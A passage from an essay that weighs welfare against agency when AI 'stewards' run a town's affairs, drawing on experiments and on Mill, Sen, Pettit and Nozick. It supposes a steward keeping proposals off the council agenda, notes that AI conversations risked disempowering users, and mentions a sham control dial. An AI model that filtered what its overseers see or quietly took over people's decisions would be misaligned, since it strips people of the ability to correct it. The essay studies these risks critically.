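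The ICECAP-A defines autonomy as "being able to be independent". A woman who directs an assistant all day might call herself fully independent or hardly independent at all, depending on whether she thinks of making decisions or carrying them out. The weight given to autonomy therefore can't show how much people value making decisions and how much they value carrying them out.

Flynn and colleagues found that the average combines two groups of similar size with sharply different priorities. They estimate that autonomy accounts for about 14% of the distance from worst to best in the group that cared most about attachment, and 22% in the group that cared most about stability. Lonelier people tended to put more weight on stability and autonomy and less on attachment. They may have stopped hoping for company, or people who care less about company may end up with less of it.

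### Paying to make the decision

People might want control only because they expect to choose better than anyone else would. Economists have designed experiments that remove this reason and test whether people will still pay to make the decision themselves.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants as a principal and an agent. Whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort raised the chance of success. The principal started with the right and stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand it over. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

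Each alternative amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later, the experimenters offered the principals the same gambles with no decision attached and measured how much money each gamble was worth to them. On average, the gamble that came with giving up the right was worth 16.7% more than the one that came with keeping it. If keeping the right came with a gamble worth 10 francs, principals typically wanted one worth about 11.70 francs to give it up. The experimenters interpret the difference as the value of holding the right for its own sake.

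In that experiment, the principal's decision also affected the agent, so some principals may have enjoyed having power over someone else. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, studied control over a person's own earnings. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately reported how likely they thought each was to succeed. Given these beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

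Suppose a woman can win £20 by betting that either she or her partner will answer a question correctly. If she thinks she has a 60% chance and her partner 66%, betting on herself lowers her expected winnings from £13.20 to £12, or by about 9%. Recording beliefs matters because many people overrate themselves. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs and wanted only money. A desire for control was needed to explain only 34% of the difference.

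In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) tested a similar preference with a simpler method and 1,422 people online. Each participant first made ten choices between lotteries, which the researchers used to find two lotteries she liked equally. They then offered her a series of prices for choosing between those two herself instead of letting a stranger choose. Because she liked both equally, choosing had no practical benefit.

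| Willingness to pay | Share of participants | Average amount, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| To choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| To let the stranger choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The overall average was 5.0% in favour of choosing. Students in a laboratory gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one group of online participants. But more than a quarter of people would pay to avoid choosing. An average rate of exchange between welfare and control would therefore misdescribe both residents who want to manage their own savings and those who are relieved not to.

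When participants could leave the decision to a coin toss, the average amount they would give up to keep it fell by half. This suggests that people wanted control partly to make the choice themselves and partly to stop another person from making it for them. A steward differs from both a stranger and a coin toss, so people might give up more or less to keep a decision from it than from either.

Freundt and colleagues also found that people's willingness to pay was unrelated to their answers to the World Values Survey question about freedom and control. A survey team therefore can't infer how much residents value control from how much control they say they have.

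### Freedom against happiness

These experiments concern one decision at a time. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues had about 4,600 Americans choose between options that differed in several aspects of life. One option might offer slightly more freedom and the other slightly more happiness. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much a small increase in one aspect counts compared with a small increase in another.

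Freedom was among the aspects with high weights, alongside family, health, security, personal values, happiness and life satisfaction. If people wanted freedom only because it made them happy, they would have little reason to choose it when the other option offered more happiness. People might still want it for other benefits, such as earning more or looking after their families. The choices were also hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by picking freedom.

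The weights convert a change in freedom into an equivalent change in happiness. If the weights were, hypothetically, 0.8 for freedom and 1 for happiness, gaining one point of happiness would make up for losing 1.25 points of freedom. The calculation is reliable only for changes about as small as the ones in the survey.

### Keeping control over an AI

People have shown a similar reluctance to give up control in recent experiments with AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI adviser suggested offers, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own offers, and in the third an AI delegate could make the offers itself. The same model powered all three, and players could always act without it.

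The AI adviser was the option 44% of players liked best, while only 19% liked the AI delegate best. Yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The AI made better offers than people did in every game, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its offers.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people will give up earnings for control, because players may not have realised that the delegate would earn them more. The experimenters had also told the AI what each chip was worth to its player. A steward has to work out what its owner wants and may get this wrong, a risk that the game left out.

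In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game with AI partners and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. They usually chose the partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one with fixed or hidden settings, even after the researchers allowed for their scores with each partner. They also judged the adjustable partner to be more predictable and effective.

A little control may be enough to satisfy people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people rejected algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly alter the result. A steward company could exploit this by giving residents a dial that changes very little. Residents would then stop giving up welfare to keep control, even though the company was making the decisions.

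The rate also varies with the task, so a single rate would overstate how much welfare people will give up for control over booking flights and understate it for therapy. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* each judged nine tasks from different areas of life. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than mental health, physical health or professional work. They favoured automation more when they expected it to save them money, and less when they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling.

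### From small choices to a whole society

The sums in these experiments were small. In the study by Freundt and colleagues, one of the two lotteries had an expected value of less than £1.35, so the average price of choosing was under 7p. We can't infer from what people pay to keep one trivial decision how much they would want in return for giving up their last important one.

The weights from care research show that the effect of a small loss of control can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. On the UK scale, falling from full to adequate control lowers the score by about 0.016. Losing all control lowers it by 0.20, rather than the 0.05 expected if every step had the same effect. Flynn and colleagues likewise found that losing the last of one's autonomy lowers the score about 2.4 times as much as the first step down from full autonomy. Researchers who survey people about the experience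 machine ask about a much larger exchange, but only as a thought experiment.

Most of the people who supplied these rates already had a lot of control. Netten and colleagues found no substantive difference between the preferences of the public and people who used care services, which is somewhat reassuring, but service users' preferences varied with their own quality of life. Both groups also lived in a society where people still ran the shops, clinics and councils.

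Using the public's weights guards against adaptation among people in care only if the public hasn't adapted too. Suppose the public gives losing control a weight of 0.20 when the stewards arrive, but only 0.10 in a new study twenty years later, after everyone has got used to them. If residents have lost control and gained 0.15 in comfort, they are 0.05 worse off under the old weights and 0.05 better off under the new ones. The survey team should keep the original weights and publish both results, because the new weights might reflect adaptation or experience that the first respondents lacked.

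People also can't weigh a loss they don't notice, so Claude users' approval of conversations that risked disempowering them doesn't show that they accepted the risk in return for something better.

Finally, private choices can add up to a result that nobody would have chosen. Suppose the clinic still has a telephone line, which is worth £60 a year as a backup to each of the 1,000 residents. A steward company offers each resident £40 a year to book only through a steward. One resident's decision has almost no effect on whether the line stays open, so each has good reason to accept. Once they all accept, the clinic closes the line, and every resident is £20 a year worse off. An economist who looked only at the contracts would wrongly conclude that £40 was enough to make up for the loss of control.

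The effects on other people can also be good. In the bargaining games, players who used the delegate raised the earnings of players who had no help by 21.6%, because the delegate's offers gave everyone better trades. Whether the effects are good or bad, the price that one person accepts doesn't include them. To find out whether residents would accept the combined result of their choices, the survey team would have to describe it to them and let them decide on it together.

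## Whether more welfare can justify less agency

Between the two surveys, the average life rating in the town rose from 8.50 to 8.56, while the number of residents with low agency rose from 240 to 500. Suppose the survey team describes this trade to the residents and asks whether it was a good one. Measured exchange rates show which trades people will accept, but people sometimes accept bad trades and refuse good ones. Whether more comfort could justify this loss of agency depends on what kind of value agency has, which philosophers disagree about.

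### Agency as a means to welfare

Hedonists think agency matters only through its effects on welfare. If a resident eats, sleeps and enjoys her friends as much as before, and never misses the decisions she used to make, a hedonist would conclude that the loss of those decisions is bad for no one.

Those effects are usually large. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what she chooses is good for her, or at least bearable, so letting people choose is normally a good way to make their lives go well. But if a steward becomes a better judge than a resident of what suits her, this reason for letting her choose disappears. Pettit expects critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson to add that the freedom to live badly looks like a luxury if it makes people's lives worse overall.

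The hedonist would approve of the town's exchange, provided she expected the gain to last. Her view is hardest to accept in the case of the council. If the steward kept off the agenda eight proposals that the council would have passed, and nobody is less happy without them, the hedonist has to conclude that nothing bad happened.

### Agency as a part of welfare

Someone who counts autonomy as part of a good life can say that residents lost something even if they never noticed. Whether each resident's overall welfare still rose depends on how the parts of a good life combine.

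After the woman in the example got a steward, her combined health and friendship score rose from 14 to 18 and her autonomy score fell from 8 to 3. Added together, her scores fell only from 22 to 21. But Sen, as Pettit reports, suggested that other good things in a life are better when a person achieves them freely. One way to express this is to multiply her combined health and friendship score by her autonomy as a fraction of 10. Her total then falls from 14 × 0.8 = 11.2 to 18 × 0.3 = 5.4, a loss of more than half.

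This view also has trouble with goals outside a person's own life, such as those of a volunteer who exhausts herself at a homeless shelter. If her success counts towards her welfare, her sacrifice starts to look like self-interest, but if it doesn't, the total leaves out much of what she uses her agency for.

### Two values to weigh

Sen treats agency and well-being as separate, so he can say that the volunteer's evening was bad for her and still worth it. If a steward improves a man's diet and follows his wishes as closely as he did himself, his well-being rises and his agency doesn't fall, so the two don't need to be weighed against each other. When the two measures move in opposite directions, people have to judge whether the gain justifies the loss, and they may judge differently for different parts of life. Residents might happily give up control over groceries in return for better food,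 but refuse to give up control over the council for a similar gain.

Robeyns notes that a group can settle such weights by voting or deliberating. But the town's residents would have to use the same ability they are trying to value. If only 2 of 12 proposals about the stewards reach the council, a proposal to give control more weight may not reach it either. Residents would do better to set the weights before the stewards arrive, or to have human clerks run the agenda while they decide.

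If agency has a fixed, finite weight, a large enough gain in comfort makes up for losing all agency. Many people find that unacceptable. They can instead let the weight rise steeply as a person's last options disappear, or set a minimum level of agency.

### A minimum that no comfort can buy

The best argument for a minimum level of agency is that people need some agency to accept or refuse an exchange. A resident with enough control can trade some of it for comfort and reverse the trade if she finds it was a mistake. Below some level, she can no longer object, leave or bargain for better terms, so she has no say in later exchanges. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities sets minimums of this kind.

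Pettit considers a stricter rule, which gives capabilities "lexical priority" over how well people can expect to live, so that no gain in welfare can justify any loss of capability. Without exceptions, the rule would forbid a resident from giving up her choice of cheese in exchange for a cure for her arthritis. Pettit suggests the priority only for normal circumstances, and accepts that people may be better off giving up their independence than starving. A minimum is easier to defend because it lets people trade capabilities for welfare above that level.

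Suppose the town sets the minimum at the survey team's cut-off, so that nobody should fall short in three or more of the six areas of life. The 240 residents below the line in the first survey already had a complaint, and no rise in the average life rating, whether 0.06 or a whole point, could make up for the increase in their number to 500. But the line treats a resident with three shortfalls very differently from one with two, and everyone in town could lose control of two areas without anyone crossing it.

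### Living on a company's goodwill

Republican philosophers, including Pettit, would object to the town's exchange even if nobody fell below the minimum, because residents would still depend on the company's goodwill. In a variation on Pettit's case of the generous ruler, the subjects can keep the food centres and hospitals open by flattering the ruler, his family and his favourites. They live well, but living this way seriously damages "their very status as persons".

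G. A. Cohen held that a person has access to whatever she actually has, no matter how she came to have it. This has some force, since a child cured in the ruler's hospital is healthy whatever the ruler's motives were. Pettit agrees that the ruler's subjects are much better off than before, but thinks their dependence still seriously reduces the quality of their lives.

He also considers whether people could have security without choice, such as good care they could not opt out of. He doubts it, because anyone who can stop people from opting out can presumably also stop them from opting in. For example, a company that can prevent a resident from dismissing her steward can probably also cut her off from it.

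Republicans object to the terms on which residents have their stewards, so the council may be able to meet the objection without making residents less comfortable. It could, for example, buy the software or get a legal right to keep it running for two years after the company withdraws. If the company refuses, the republican argument is a strong reason to look for another supplier, but a weaker reason to switch off every steward immediately, since some residents have no other way to get food or medicine.

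### What the experience machine shows about agency

A thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) seems to show that comfort isn't enough. Nozick imagined a tank in which electrodes would stimulate a person's brain to give her any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel. She would believe it was really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

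Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students whether they would enter an experience machine, and most said no. Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Some were told that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaire artists in Monaco.

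Other versions are about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Weijers made Boris's machine life much more enjoyable than his real one, while Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to asking people about themselves.

| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
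|---|---|---|
| Nozick's version | 79 students | 16% |
| Already in the machine, with prison outside | 24 students | 87% |
| Already in the machine, with wealth in Monaco outside | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, with more enjoyment in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| For Boris, with equal happiness | 81 people online | 10% |
| For oneself, with more enjoyment in the machine | 140 people online | 42% |
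| The same, after family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 people online | 68% |

The prison result is unsurprising, but half the students in the Monaco version would have given up real wealth to stay where they were. That version had only 24 students, so the 95% interval for this share runs from about 31% to 69%. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) argues that status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are, may help explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

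Wanting things to stay the same may also be reasonable. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the person knows, and Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asks whether minding that loss is a bias. The last row of the table suggests that other people are a large part of why participants choose to stay in reality.

Rowland's result shows that reality matters to most people when happiness is equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises the survey for not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. Even a very slight preference would produce this result, so it doesn't show how much happiness people would give up for reality.

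These surveys are weak evidence about agency, because the machine takes away real choices, real friends and contact with reality together. Weijers's work includes one rough test of agency alone. In an earlier version of the Boris story, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students chose the machine for him. In the later version, people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and 55% of students chose it. We would expect a fall if students valued agency, but chance could easily explain this one.

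Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced. This machine is closer to a steward. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

A better experiment would give Boris two equally happy lives in the real world, with the same friends, and have a steward make his decisions in one of them. Half the participants would read that he already has the steward, and half that he doesn't. All of them could answer that neither life is better. Suppose 80% choose the life without a steward when Boris has none, but only 40% do when he already has one. Attachment to the status quo would then explain much of the preference for control. The town's vote might change just as much between a referendum held before the stewards arrived and one held ten years later, so neither should settle the matter alone.

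### Agreeing to give up control

Some residents may want to sign their control away. A woman might, for example, give a steward permanent authority over her money, home and medical care in return for a larger house. In *On Liberty*, Mill discusses a more extreme case, a man who sells himself into slavery, and agrees with the law that such a contract should be void. He argues that the principle of freedom can't require that the man be "free not to be free", because the reason for leaving people's choices alone is respect for their liberty, and this man would use his liberty to give up all future use of it.

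The argument is partly about evidence. If a resident keeps her steward for a year, that is some evidence that it suits her, but only if she could have dismissed it in any month. A permanent contract removes that option.

Under Mill's rule, the contract isn't enforced, so she can still live exactly as it describes, but the company can't hold her to it after she changes her mind. This makes the rule less paternalistic than it may seem, though it does override a competent adult's decision about her own life. At 75 she may have values and illnesses that she didn't have at 45 and couldn't have known about when she signed.

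Mill accepted that people continually have to limit their own freedom in order to get by. He thought people should probably have some way out of any contract that is not about money, but that someone who leaves an agreement may owe something to those who relied on it. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. The town could likewise let each steward's authority lapse every two years unless the steward's owner renews it.

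Consent is an even weaker justification when the decision affects people who never gave it. Mill thought that people's freedom to run their own lives doesn't extend to the decisions they make on somebody else's behalf. Suppose all 1,000 adults vote to make the stewards permanent. If 25 of them die or move away each year and 25 young adults take their places, then after twenty years about half the adults will never have voted on the question.

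Every generation makes some decisions for the next, from where to put the roads to how to write a constitution. The objection is to decisions that later generations have no practical way to change. Mill wanted the state to require an education for every child. For similar reasons, the town could require schools to teach children to shop, bank and run a meeting without a steward, so that as adults they could realistically use their right to dismiss the stewards.

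### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even a hedonist has a reason to protect agency, because the stewards' idea of a good life might be wrong. *On Liberty* praises individuals and voluntary groups for trying "varied experiments", and says government operations tend to be the same everywhere. Mill thought a central administration controlling most of society would be more dangerous the more efficient it was. A company that runs every steward in town could similarly apply one mistaken view of welfare to everybody.

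The harm a mistake does depends on whether people can correct it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a one-in-five chance the stewards have overlooked something important, such as loneliness. If they haven't, each resident gains 0.5 points a year on the life scale for fifty years. If they have, each resident loses 3 points a year. Residents who have kept control notice the problem and return to their old lives after five years, while the loss continues for all fifty years for those who haven't.

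| | Total if the view is right | Total if it is wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Residents can correct it** | +25 | −15 | +17 |
| **Residents can't correct it** | +25 | −150 | −10 |

The ability to correct the mistake is worth 27 points to each resident, even though the calculation assigns no value to agency itself. This could justify spending quite a lot on staffed bank counters and regular drills to preserve that ability.

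The argument weakens as the stewards become more reliable. If the chance of a serious mistake were 1%, the ability to correct it would be worth only 1.35 points. But residents who can no longer check the stewards' work would have little basis for believing that figure. They also need to recognise a mistake before they can correct it, and people who have forgotten what life was like before may not notice that they are lonelier.

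### The victims of human control

People also make terrible mistakes when they are in charge. Pettit concedes that when people are given freedom, some go hungry, homeless or without medical care that they could have had. Suppose mistakes with medicines kill 3 of the town's 1,000 adults a year when residents manage their own, but only 1 when stewards do it. If the council bans stewards from handling medicines, two more people a year will die. Some of them may be patients who depended on a relative and never asked for human control.

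Mill accepted that people should do some things themselves, such as serving on juries, even if officials would do them better, because the practice improves their judgement. But a confused jury may convict an innocent defendant, who might reasonably object to being harmed for the sake of the jurors' education.

This is a strong objection to insisting on direct control. It is weaker against letting stewards handle the medicines while residents can still change the stewards' instructions or dismiss them. That arrangement would probably prevent most of the extra deaths, but some residents would take the task back and make a fatal mistake. A council that can overrule the stewards could also use them to mistreat a minority. Anyone who defends human control as a safeguard against error should therefore count the people it harms and compare that harm with the risk of a mistake that nobody could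 undo.

### Living well without being needed

Some writers on automated abundance think people could lose much of their influence over the world and still live well. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for many people and that they should welcome its automation. He also worries that machines will leave people receiving benefits they had little part in producing. In response, he considers whether people could merge with technology to keep up with the machines, or put their efforts into games and similar pursuits that have little effect on the outside world.

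Danaher prefers the games, where players choose goals, develop skills and can really fail, so their lives needn't resemble life in Nozick's tank. A retired accountant in the town might lose control of her savings but gain agency elsewhere by becoming an excellent chess player. Her skill at chess would not give her a say over who runs the building where she plays. A survey team that added her control over chess to her control over money might wrongly report that she had lost nothing.

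In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines can do everything useful better than people. Even exercise might have no practical purpose if machines could keep people fit. Bostrom argues that life there could still be very good, with great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people do for their own sake. Some purposes would also require a person's own effort. For example, a machine couldn't bake a cake for you if your friend wanted one you had baked yourself.

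Bostrom largely sets aside how people would safely reach a world without necessary work. His argument is therefore a reason to think that life in such a world can be good, but not a reason to hand over political power to get there. People might be able to have the comfort and leisure while keeping the right to remove the machines from power.

### One sum, two figures or a floor

The different views of agency require different measures.

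| View | What the survey team should report |
|---|---|
| **Agency matters only through its effects on welfare** | One sum, the welfare expected over time, including the risk of mistakes that nobody can correct |
| **Agency is a part of welfare** | One sum that includes agency, with the formula for combining the parts |
| **Agency and welfare are separate values** | Two figures, with any weights left to a public decision |
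| **Nobody should fall below a minimum of agency** | A welfare figure with a floor, given as the number of people below the minimum |
| **Nobody should depend on a master's goodwill** | A welfare figure with a different floor, which people meet only if nobody can end their control at will |

Average welfare and average agency scores are not enough for all of these methods. Suppose everyone in one town scores 6 out of 10 for agency, while in a second town half the residents score 9 and half score 3. Both towns average 6, but if the minimum is 4, half the residents of the second town fall below it and nobody in the first does. The formula that multiplies comfort by autonomy also requires both scores for each person. The survey team should therefore keep each resident's two scores together, so that it can calculate either kind of sum, report the two figures or count the people below a minimum.

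Those scores can't show whether residents depend on a company's goodwill. One clause in the stewards' contract could put all 1,000 residents below the republican floor, including those who score 10 for agency.
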